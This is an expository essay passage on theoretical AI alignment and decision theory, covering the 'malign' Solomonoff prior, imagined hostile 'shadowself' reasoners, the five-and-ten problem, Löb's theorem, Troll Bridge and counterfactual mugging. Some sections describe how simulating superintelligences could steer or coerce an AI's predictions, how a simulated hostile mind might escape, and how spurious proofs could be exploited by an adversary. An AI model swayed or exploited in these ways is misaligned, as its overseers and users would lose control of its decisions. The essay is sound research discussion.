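In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth partly accepts Christiano's argument. Wyeth had earlier held that if simulators explained the data well, people should take them seriously too. In that case the predictor's belief would be sound, and nothing would have leaked. Wyeth changed position because the Solomonoff prior ignores the fact that any real predictor is a physical thing inside the world it predicts. The prior therefore assigns a low probability to the data coming from a robot's camera rather than from somewhere else, such as the inside of a star. Simulators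 interested only in decision-makers would largely explain why the data comes from the camera, so their hypothesis gets more credit than it deserves.

A different objection, from a reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, is that given enough data, the predictor does as well as the best program in any world that a computer could simulate, so inhabitants who distort its predictions eventually lose their influence. But they might need only one wrong prediction at the right moment. The reviewer also points out that the guarantee does not cover a world that responds to the predictor's output, as ours would if people acted on its predictions.

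The inhabitants would also face practical difficulties. They can't tell from observation which part of their universe the program prints, and it may have started printing long before they evolved. Xu answers that they could send their message through many likely channels at once. Any rival program would also need a complicated rule for when and where to start reading. Inhabitants of different universes might want opposite things and cancel each other out, but a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that one universe could still dominate.

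Xu accepts that the problem may not matter in practice, because no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly. The usual response is that computers can approximate it. The prior also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and defenders reply that the effect of this choice fades as data accumulate. Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that these two defences are in tension, so a result about the ideal predictor may not carry over to one that somebody could build.

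Others think the danger does not depend on Solomonoff's method. In another review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that a predictor is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and can reason about which universes produce intelligent life. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction.

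The argument still needs strong premises, many of which Wyeth lists. The simulators' universe must have simple laws and a lot of computing power. Life must evolve there, probably fairly early, because specifying a very late moment takes extra bits. The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes. The predictor's own universe must be computable, and the predictor must be able to reason about theirs. Wyeth sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

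A wisdom tournament meets several of these conditions by design. The AI imagines a reasoner, the shadowself, gives it hostile goals and much of the AI's own intelligence, and pays attention to what it does. But the AI can read the shadowself's thoughts, whereas Solomonoff's predictor only compares the outputs of programs. The tournament's safety therefore depends heavily on how well the AI understands those thoughts.

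### Refusing to imagine hostile minds

Yudkowsky's later writing is more cautious. He warns in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* that a distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of an AI, so the original could not tell whether it was one of them. *Modeling distant superintelligences*, a page on Arbital, a reference site to which he contributed, recommends that an AI not model alien civilisations that might contain such minds. The page extends the rule against having hostile superintelligences nearby to simulated ones, because a simulated one might escape from the AI imagining it.

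This might be hard to enforce. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes an AI that notices a strange block whenever it tries to think about distant superintelligences in relation to its values, and correctly infers that its creators put it there. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one person proposes that the AI instead refuse to do what simulators want, so that they have no reason to simulate it. Another replies that the AI needs beliefs to work out its situation, and those beliefs may be the ones under attack.

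The Arbital page makes an exception if the designers are extremely confident in the AI's values and robustness. In the 2001 proposal, Yudkowsky meant wisdom tournaments to help give designers that confidence, but by the later standard they would need much of it before they could let the AI imagine a hostile version of itself.

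## Weighing an action one will not take: the five-and-ten problem

Agents routinely reason from false premises about themselves when making ordinary decisions. Suppose a woman choosing between the bus and the train works out what would happen if she took each, then takes the train. The premise "I take the bus" was false, but she reasoned from it, and the long wait in the rain that it implied is part of why she took the train.

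People easily weigh actions they will not take, perhaps because they seldom know what they will do until they have finished comparing. A program that can read its own code might know before then. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) consider a program and a world that both follow fixed rules. The program will take exactly one action, so every alternative it considers is a world in which its rules produce a result that they do not actually produce. It still has to know what would happen in those worlds to rank its options, and they argue that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to work this out.

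### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difficulty with an easy choice. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The agent is part of the world it acts on, unlike someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and can treat it as a machine that turns button presses into pictures. The agent's own choice is therefore a fact about its world, and the agent may already know it.

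That knowledge defeats one standard way of choosing. Evidential decision theory judges an action by how well things would probably go, given the news that the agent takes it. The probability of an outcome *o*, given an action *a*, is

P(*o* | *a*) = P(*o* and *a*) / P(*a*).

If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, the probability that it takes the 10 is zero. The top and bottom of the fraction are then both zero, so the fraction is undefined. The agent therefore cannot rank its options, whereas the builder who gave high costs a probability of zero could still rank his, although the ranking ignored those costs.

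If the agent is slightly unsure that it will avoid an action, the fraction has a value, but that value may lead to a bad choice. Suppose a robot nearly always takes the left-hand path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. If it learned that it had gone right, it should expect to be damaged and to fall into a ditch. So it goes left, even if the right-hand path is better for a working robot. Soares and Fallenstein add that if such an agent learned it had chosen the better option, it would give up a lot to have itself reset.

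### A proof that ten dollars is worth nothing

An agent could try to use proofs instead of probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that knows its own code and the code of its world, in which it receives whatever it takes. It spends some time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the 5, even though taking the 10 would give it more.

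The explanation starts with the meaning of "if" in ordinary logic, where "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Whenever A is false, the statement is true, whatever B may be. Mathematicians need this rule because "if a number is divisible by 4, it is even" has to hold for every whole number, including 3. But the rule also means that if the program takes the 5, then "if I take the 10, I get 0" and "if I take the 10, I get 10" are both true.

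Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The program can reason as follows.

1. Suppose there is a proof of S.
2. Given enough time, I will find it. It puts 5 above 0, so I will take the 5.
3. I will then get 5, which makes the first half of S true.
4. I will not take the 10, which makes the second half of S true, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if there is a proof of S, S is true.

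This seems harmless, since it says only what would follow if there were a proof. But Löb's theorem, published in 1955, turns line 5 into a proof of S. The theorem applies to systems of logic that can describe their own proofs. Write □P for "P is provable". Then

□(□P → P) → □P.

In words, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The program has proved this implication for S, so it can prove S. It finds the proof and takes the 5.

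By the theorem, a sound system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because one would expect a sound system to be able to prove it for every statement. The usual derivation uses a self-referential sentence L, defined as "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove both L and that L is provable, so it can prove P. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, P is true. This is L itself, and the system has now proved it. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

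*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the conditions that this derivation uses, apart from the self-referring sentence. The system can draw ordinary inferences from what it has proved, it can prove that its theorems are provable, and it can prove that it can prove this. Standard logics of knowledge and belief meet the same conditions, with "known" or "believed" in place of "provable". Several also assume that whatever an agent knows is true. If such a logic allows self-referring sentences, Löb's theorem and this assumption together make every sentence provable, including contradictions.

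The five-and-ten program is consistent. It proves S, takes the 5, and S is true. Its mistake is to use S as a reason for its choice. In the leaks described earlier, something imaginary was treated as real. Here, a fact about the real agent, that it takes the 5, enters the hypothesis that it takes the 10 and contradicts it. Nichols and Stich supposed that a child's mind removes the beliefs that contradict a game before she works out what happens in it. The program doesn't remove the contradictory fact, so it can derive any conclusion about taking the 10.

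Demski and Garrabrant point out that a person could also reach an absurd conclusion about the option she rejects. She might reason that if she took the 5, she would have to be blind. This does her no harm, because she takes the 10 anyway. The program's absurd conclusion is about the 10, the better option, and experience never corrects that conclusion because the program never takes the 10.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that this program is rigged, since it takes the 5 when it finds a certain proof and the 10 by default. They also consider a fairer program, which takes whichever action looks better in the first proof it finds. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the correct proof is very short. But someone could rewrite the world's code to do the same thing in a more complicated way. This makes the correct proof longer but hardly lengthens the spurious one, so the program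 may find the spurious one first. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) treats this as a weakness that an enemy could exploit. A spurious proof could lead an agent known to act on proofs about its own behaviour to take any action, whether someone showed it the proof or it found the proof itself.

### Defying the proof

One repair adds a rule, called the chicken rule, at the top of the program. If the program ever proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. The rule breaks the argument at line 2. The program can easily prove "if I take the 10, I get 10" from the code of its world. If it also had a proof of S, which gives 0 for the same action, it could conclude that it does not take the 10, and the rule would then make it take the 10. A proof of S would no longer make S true, so Löb's theorem could no longer be used to prove S.

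As long as the logic is consistent, the agent never finds a proof that would trigger this threat, so it never has to carry it out. The drawback is that the agent can't rule out any of its own actions, however terrible. For example, a robot with this rule at the edge of a cliff can't prove that it won't step off.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that gets a similar protection from the order of its search. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, that one of its actions leads to that outcome, and it takes the first action for which it finds a proof. Suppose it could prove that it will not take the 5. It could then also prove "if I take the 5, I get 10", because the "if" clause is false. If it came to that proof first, it would take the 5 and contradict what it had proved.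 (If it has already found a genuine way to get 10, it may well be able to prove that it won't take the 5, but by then this does no harm.)

No computer could run this program as written, because it has to know whether a proof exists, however long. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best choice, and they think it fails as a definition too. The protection works only when the program is choosing for itself, not when it judges another program's options. In their example, the other program always prints "Low", and printing "High" is worth 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. One can prove in arithmetic that the other program never prints "Med", and therefore also that if it prints "Med", it gets 3, so "Med" may be rated the best option. Soares and Fallenstein are not sure what the right answer would be. They ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent, and what it would mean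 for the rock to have chosen "High".

### Exploring at random

An agent can also learn what an action leads to by sometimes taking it. Under epsilon-exploration, it takes each action with a small probability, such as one in a hundred, whatever it thinks of the action. An agent that faces the five-and-ten choice many times will then sometimes take the 10 and learn that doing so yields 10.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why an agent needs such experience even if it doesn't rely on proofs. The agents it discusses take their beliefs from a simulated market in which traders bet on unsettled statements. A trader can bet that a certain action would turn out badly. The agent then avoids the action, so the trader loses no money and can repeat the bet in the next round. Any test of belief by betting has this problem, because a bet on what would happen if an agent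 did something is called off when the agent doesn't do it. Exploration settles some of these bets by having the agent sometimes take actions it would otherwise avoid.

The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its normal choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do, which is close to the chicken rule.

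Even then, an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken habitually. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an exploring agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants somebody who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A theft resulting from a rare random choice may go unpredicted or unpunished, so the agent learns that stealing is worthwhile. If it then makes stealing its policy, the interviewer sees this in the code and does not hire it.

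### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule has a stranger drawback. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski presents a problem devised by Sam Eisenstat, in which an agent must get across a river by taking a bridge, for a payoff of 10, or wading, for a payoff of 0. A troll under the bridge blows it up, for a payoff of −10, if the agent takes the bridge "for a dumb reason". In the basic version, the troll does this only if the agent takes the bridge and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, meaning that its axioms prove a contradiction. Almost every mathematician thinks arithmetic is consistent, so the agent should presumably take the bridge.

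Suppose the agent works like Soares and Fallenstein's program. It searches for a proof that some action brings 10, then for a proof that some action brings 0. In each search, it checks crossing before wading. Let B be the statement "if I cross, I get −10".

1. Suppose B is provable, and suppose I cross.
2. I cross only if I have found a proof that crossing brings 10 or 0.
3. That proof and the proof of B give crossing two different payoffs. Together they prove that I do not cross.
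4. A proof that I do not cross yields a proof that crossing brings 10, since the "if" clause is false. This is the first thing I look for, and finding it makes me cross. Arithmetic can check all this, so it also proves that I cross.
5. Arithmetic has now proved that I cross and that I do not. It is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and I get −10.
6. So if B is provable, B is true.

By Löb's theorem, B is provable. The agent proves that crossing brings −10 and that wading brings 0, and it wades. (Demski's own version applies the theorem inside the assumption that the agent crosses. One commenter objected that this step isn't valid in general. The order above avoids the objection by making the crossing part of B.)

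Wading across the river may be reasonable for an agent that acts only on proof. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent could never prove the bridge safe. Demski objects that the agent becomes certain the bridge would blow up, reasoning as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing the bridge.

The fault is harder to excuse in a version with probabilities. This agent crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, which is a form of the chicken rule, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing brings the explosion, and suppose it crosses anyway. Crossing had the lower expected utility, so the agent must have followed the rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again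 turns this argument into a proof that crossing brings the explosion, so the agent stays off the bridge. It would give up a payoff of 10 to avoid any loss from the explosion, even a millionth of a point, because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion.

Exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes random crossings. Demski claims that a market-based agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and stop. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that explores and learns without reasoning about its own logic. Such an agent might still never learn to cross, but it would cross if it started out confident enough that the bridge was safe.

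An earlier mathematical version of the problem challenged another proposed repair, Garrabrant's conjecture that one can recognise what would really follow from an action partly by how short the proof is. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, the agent gets 10 for one action if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, and 5 for any other action. There is a short proof that the first action does not bring 10, and any proof that it does is much longer, so the conjecture picks the wrong answer. The post attributes the error to reasoning that is "causally backwards". The agent's search for proofs causes its action, but the argument starts from the action and infers what the search must have found.

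Several commenters on *Troll Bridge* defended the agent, arguing that its conclusion about itself is correct because, given its code, it would cross only if arithmetic were inconsistent. Demski answers with a chess player who sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves, so she should not make the move. Her only evidence that she is a poor player is the move itself, and she cannot tell whether the move is poor until she has worked out what it leads to. The comparison is more persuasive for the version with probabilities. Demski concedes that the agent that needs proof may be closer to a sane case, since it has an independent reason to stay off the bridge.

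Agents that reason about themselves can be misled by spurious proofs if they lack something like the chicken rule, but agents that have it can refuse to cross the troll's bridge. In the comments, Demski proposes that an agent should learn from experience what its actions lead to, even where this conflicts with what it could deduce. An agent that had crossed many similar bridges would then expect to get across this one. A critic objects that such an agent ignores conclusive evidence. Demski replies that any solution has to give up something of this kind, because an agent whose expectations follow everything it can prove will not cross.

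He does not think real systems are likely to meet trolls. Demski and Garrabrant also say they are not worried that future machines will get stuck by inferring their own actions. They study these cases because choosing the larger of two sums of money ought to be easy to explain, but nobody has explained it.

### Cutting the decision off from its causes

When the woman choosing between the bus and the train imagines taking the bus, she keeps the past as it is and considers only what would follow. Causal decision theory turns this into a procedure, which Soares and Fallenstein describe using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs, where arrows run from causes to effects. The agent removes every arrow leading into the point that represents its action, sets the action to "take the 10", and follows the remaining arrows forward to see what it would get.

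This solves the five-and-ten problem. The agent's code and whatever it has proved about itself affect the action only through the arrows it removed, so they can't contradict the supposition. The agent plans with the cut graph and keeps the whole graph as its model of the real world. Even when it is certain that it will take the 5, it can calculate that taking the 10 would bring 10, so it takes the 10.

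Someone has to choose where to cut the graph. In an accurate description of a machine, many transistors together produce the decision. Replacing them with a single node marked "decision" may leave out the heat they generate. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent for which this heat would matter, because it might overheat if it thinks too hard.

A cut can also separate two actions that must be the same. Suppose two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program using causal decision theory compares its actions while holding fixed the probability *p* that the other cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so it defects. Its twin does the same, and each gets 1 instead of 2. Many decision theorists accept this result because neither program can influence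 the other. Soares and Fallenstein object that the calculation depends on cases in which identical programs do different things, which cannot happen.

According to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), causal decision theory picks the action with the best effects, while functional decision theory picks the best output for the agent's decision procedure, counting the effects everywhere that procedure runs. A functional decision theorist supposes that the procedure gives a different answer, which changes both twins' choices together. It compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented the theory to philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, using the term "subjunctive dependence" for the link between two things that run the same procedure. The theory is closely related to updateless decision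 theory, whose agents would pay after losing a coin toss for the sake of the case where they won.

"This procedure returns 10" is harder to suppose than "I take the 10". Both are false of an agent that takes the 5, but one can picture the agent's hand reaching for the other bill. If the procedure returns 5, the claim that it returns 10 is false in the way that "7 is even" is false. An agent that supposes it has to decide which other mathematical facts change as well. An exact copy of the procedure should also return 10, but the copy might be written in another programming language, and the agent would have to recognise it. Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent that does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time, and one that acts only on a rough guess about the agent. They know of no general way to work out how far the change should spread.

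*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how several learning agents behave together, leaves that decision to the person analysing the game. It notes that game theory usually assumes the other players would carry on as before if one player changed its behaviour. The paper replaces this assumption with an explicit statement of how the agents are related, which everyone agrees on in advance. Mutual cooperation can then be stable in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. An outside analyst can use this statement to judge whether an agent has chosen well, but an agent inside the game would have to work out the relations for itself.

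### If Hobbes had squared the circle

According to one comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, the five-and-ten problem comes from using the "if" of logic in place of the "if" in "if I had taken the bus, I would have got wet". Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed a well-known theory of the second kind of "if". Roughly, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B happens in the possible worlds that are most like ours except that A happens in them. In the most similar worlds where the speaker takes the bus, she gets wet, whether or not she actually takes it.

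Replacing one "if" with the other is not enough when the premise is impossible. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) gives two examples about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with a ruler and compass: "if Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" and "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured". On the standard theory both are true, because there is no possible world in which Hobbes succeeds, and so none that could make either statement false. An agent that cannot take the 10 can therefore again conclude that taking it would yield nothing.

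Philosophers call these conditionals counterpossibles, and they disagree about whether all of them are true. Timothy Williamson accepts that they all are, because he values the stronger logic this view allows. Opponents reply that people do distinguish between them, as when a mathematician assumes something impossible and works out what would follow. Daniel Nolan added impossible worlds to the theory and treated any possible world as more like ours than any impossible one. Ordinary conditionals then behave as before, and the one about the sick children can be false.

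If logic needn't hold in impossible worlds, it is unclear what anyone could infer about them. Huang and Wen therefore divide these worlds into those that obey the laws of logic and those that break them. They assume that gold could not have had the atomic number 50, but a world where it did would contain no contradiction, so one can still use ordinary logic there and conclude that gold would still be a metal. The usual inferences fail only in the second group.

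An agent's false premise about its own procedure fits neither group comfortably. It contains no contradiction on its face, but it contradicts arithmetic, from which one can calculate what the procedure returns. To avoid the contradiction, the agent has to give up some of arithmetic, and it has to know which parts. Huang and Wen's logic has a component that selects the relevant worlds for each premise, but their rules for it do not determine whether the agent gets 10 or nothing in the selected worlds where the procedure returns 10. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, identifies this as one of the main challenges for functional decision theory, and notes that the theory's proponents admit they have no full account of counterpossibles.

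The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the theory needs the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood, since the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this". Such agents are possible, even if they follow some other decision theory, so the agent would be supposing something possible. But it would have to stop taking for granted which procedure it runs, an assumption the theory makes without explanation. It would also need to know which of these possible agents to imagine, because the robot that takes the right-hand path after a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits is also the kind of agent who goes right.

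## Paying for a coin toss that went the other way

A woman who takes the train may imagine taking the bus to compare the two, but she does not buy a bus ticket. In 2009 Vladimir Nesov described a case in which someone must decide whether to pay money for the sake of an outcome she knows did not happen.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a being called Omega that never lies and can predict what anyone would do in a given situation. Omega tells a woman that it tossed a fair coin and that, because the coin landed tails, it is asking her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay after tails. Paying changes nothing else, and she will never meet Omega again.

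| What she does if asked after tails | Result if heads | Result if tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +10,000 | −100 | +4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × (−$100) = $4,950. Once she knows the coin landed tails, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing. Both calculations are correct, and the dispute is over which one she should act on.

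The builder who promised to split his job in return for a rebate faced a similar choice when the price came in low, but he had signed an agreement. Nesov notes that someone who knew about Omega's game in advance could also bind herself, by contracting with a third party to lose $1,000 if she refuses to pay. After tails, she would hand over $100 to save $1,000, without having to consider heads. Nesov rules this out by having the woman first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so she has no contract and has not even made a plan.

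### Choosing a policy from the earlier odds

According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, an agent who follows either of the standard theories, causal or evidential decision theory, will refuse Omega when the request comes, although she would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

Later in 2009, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed an agent that pays. The agent is a program choosing what to output when it receives a certain input. It examines a description of the world and finds every place where that output makes a difference, and here there are two. If the coin lands tails, the output determines whether the program loses $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega works out what the program would output after tails, and this determines whether the program gets $10,000. The program gives each branch the probability it had before the toss, so it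 pays.

An agent of this kind is called updateless, because it acts on the policy that looked best before it received its evidence. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for a later version, which chooses a whole policy at once. A policy *f* assigns an output to every possible input. Its value is

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where *E* is a possible history of the world, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent follows *f*, and *U*(*E*) is how good the history is. The agent finds the policy with the highest value before looking at any input. When an input arrives, it looks up what the policy prescribes.

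This agent's bets show that it knows how the coin landed, even though it never lowers the weight of heads to zero. Suppose that after tails a stranger offers it, for $40, a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. A policy of buying the ticket after seeing tails loses $40 in the tails branch and gains nothing in the heads branch, where the agent sees heads and so doesn't buy under this policy. The agent therefore declines, like anyone who knows that the coin landed tails. Dai makes the same point with an urn of five red and five white balls. A program that picks the best policy for predicting each draw always gives red a probability equal to the share of red balls still in the urn, as ordinary updating does.

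Seeing tails is therefore enough to make the agent ignore heads when it bets. Heads affects its action only when something in the heads branch depends on what the agent does after tails, as Omega's payment does. The agent also avoids the zero-probability puzzle, because it multiplies the $10,000 by its original probability of heads, one half.

### Resolute choice

Someone can refuse to pay Omega without breaking a plan. Philosophers who study plans call a chooser "sophisticated" if she predicts what she will want to do later and makes only plans she expects to carry out. Such a chooser foresees that she would not pay after tails, so she never plans to. A commenter on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) uses this theory to answer the complaint that people who refuse must be inconsistent.

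Dai replies there that even a sophisticated chooser would turn herself into someone who pays if she could rewrite her way of deciding before the toss. Her own theory therefore implies that she should stop following it, which is a different fault from breaking a plan.

A "resolute" chooser, in Edward McClennen's theory, adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out even when she would otherwise prefer to depart from it. If she knew about the game in advance, she would pay without needing a contract. What she does when Omega takes her by surprise is less clear, and the commenter finds McClennen's 1990 book unclear on what resoluteness is. It could be an ability to commit oneself, in which case she has made no commitment to honour. Or it could be a sensitivity to how one's present choice came about, in which case she might pay because her choice arose from a gamble she would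 have accepted.

An updateless agent does not need to have planned in advance, because it works out now which plan would have been best. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests describing this as something like cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. This may make the theory's advice easier to accept for people who find it absurd. But cooperation usually requires the other party to have wanted something, and the woman's past self had never heard of Omega.

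### Is it rational to pay?

A commenter on Nesov's post argues for paying by asking readers to imagine that the coin landed heads. Omega tells them it would have given them $10,000, but it predicted that they would have refused to pay $100. Readers would then wish they were the sort of person who pays, and the commenter argues that anyone who wants to be that sort of person has to pay when Omega asks.

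Another commenter offers a more familiar case. A lottery van comes to a man's house while he is out. Only two tickets are left, at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. His friend Bob buys one for him and it loses. Most people would feel that he owes Bob the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. But the man also wants to keep Bob's friendship and wants Bob to do the same another time, and he has no such reasons to pay Omega.

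LessWrong attributes to Yudkowsky the point that most people say they would pay if Omega regularly asked such questions. This point faces a similar difficulty. If Omega tosses a new coin each time, people who pay will soon actually be richer, so their willingness to pay is weak evidence about a single request after a single toss.

Critics can accept that being a person who pays is profitable and still think that paying is irrational. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) makes this kind of objection to functional decision theory, under which identical programs cooperate. In his example, a person faces two transparent boxes. The first always holds $1,000, and a predictor has put a million dollars in the second if it expected her to take only that box. Whatever she sees, she gets $1,000 more by taking both, so Schwarz thinks she should. Yet most people who take both leave with $1,000,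 while almost everyone who takes only the second leaves with a million. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that taking only the second box is rational, because they judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent.

This defence is weaker in Nesov's problem. In the box problem, we can see that people who take one box leave richer. But among people whom Omega asks for $100, those who pay always leave poorer than those who refuse. People who would pay do better on average only if we also count those whose coins landed heads, and the dispute is about whether the woman should count that outcome.

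Defenders can change the game so that paying is profitable whichever way the coin lands. Suppose that Omega asks for $100 after either heads or tails, and then pays $10,000 if the person would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while someone who always refuses gains nothing, so a refuser can no longer say that she did better in the actual world. A critic could still answer, as Schwarz does, that after heads the $100 buys the person nothing, because the $10,000 depends on what she would have done after tails.

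The case for paying also has no obvious limit. One commenter imagines that Omega would have explained how to build a safe and benevolent AI after heads, but after tails asks the agent to murder fifteen people. Another replies that anyone who seems to receive such a request is more likely to have gone mad. This is good advice for people, but it doesn't settle what to do if Omega's honesty is certain, as Nesov stipulates.

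In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai raises doubts about the updateless approach, including that it assumes agents without "indexical" values, which depend on who or where one is. People seem to have such values. Suppose the woman wants money only in the branch where she finds herself. Before the toss she cares about both branches, since she may end up in either. After tails she cares only about the tails branch. With those values, the fact that she would have agreed earlier does not show that refusing now is a mistake.

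### When the coin is a digit of pi

The coin did not land heads, but it could have. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin toss with a digit of pi. Omega says that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8, which is even, and asks for $100. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to anyone who would pay the $100 if it were even. But the digit could not have been odd, so the agent would be paying for the sake of an impossible branch.

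Omega also has to reason about something impossible. If it uses the next digit, a 5, it must work out whether a program would have paid if that digit had been even. But the program can calculate the digit itself and will find that it is odd. Nesov proposes that Omega find the part of the program that calculates the digit, replace its result with "even", and run the rest. This resembles how causal decision theory cuts an action off from its causes.

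A commenter asks what Omega would do with the premise that 1 is even. Knowing that 1 is odd affects almost everything a program does, so different ways of cutting out that knowledge would give different predictions, and the commenter concludes that none of them is objectively right. Nesov agrees that this cut would be much harder, but thinks a program's knowledge of a remote digit of pi sits in one place. The difficulty disappears if the program believes whatever Omega tells it about the digit, because Omega can then send it the message "even" and see what it does.

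Nesov's method of prediction may also give the program an ordinary reason to pay. Another commenter notes that a program whose calculation returns "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or Omega has altered the calculation to test it. If it is the altered copy, its decision to pay will earn $10,000 for the original program. The program doesn't know whether the digit is even, so it is not acting on a premise it knows to be false.

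*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument for paying even when the program is sure. Suppose an AI has to write a second program, which will play this game with the millionth digit of pi and hand over its winnings. The AI cannot calculate the digit, but the second program will be able to. The AI's only relevant decision is whether the second program should pay when asked. Writing a program that pays amounts to taking a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI should take that bet, even though the second program may find the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4 when it is asked to pay.

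*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt to build a program that would pay in such a case without also losing simple bets. The program inherits its creators' uncertainty, giving equal weight to a theory in which the digit is even and one in which it is odd, although one of these theories contradicts arithmetic. If the program chose its answer directly from those weights, it would bet as if it could not calculate the digit, so it chooses a procedure to run instead. For a simple bet, the best procedure is to calculate the digit and bet on the result, because this wins under either theory. In Omega's game, the best procedure is to pay if the digit is even, which costs $100 under the even theory and brings $10,000 under the odd one.

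An agent that honours such old uncertainty can lose a great deal. In Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), an agent that wants only paperclips controls a universe that could hold 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. Omega gave it control because the millionth digit of pi is odd. Had the digit been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could hold 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The staple-maker now asks for control, arguing that both agents would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit. The swap would have raised the paperclip-maker's expected total from half of 10^10 to half of 10^20. If the paperclip-maker keeps to this bargain, it gives up every paperclip it could have made.

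### Whose ignorance counts

With a coin, the moment before the toss seems the natural time to choose from. The digit of pi was never undecided, so the agent has to go back to a time when somebody did not know it, and people learn it at different times or not at all. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) raises a related question about where the probability of one half comes from for an ordinary coin. The woman learned of the toss and its result together, so she never thought this coin was equally likely to land either way. Nesov also allows that the coin may be deterministic. Someone who knew enough about the toss would then have expected tails all along, and would have valued a policy of paying at about −100.

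The exact probability of heads matters little in Nesov's example, since paying is the better policy if that probability was above 1 in 101. The other possibilities the agent once considered can matter much more. A commenter on Nesov's first post invents No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If No-mega has probability *p* and Omega has the rest, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so refusing is better once *p* is above about one third. Another commenter objects that No-mega should count for very little once Omega has appeared. But an updateless agent doesn't lower No-mega's weight on meeting Omega, because No-mega pays according to what the agent would do in that meeting.

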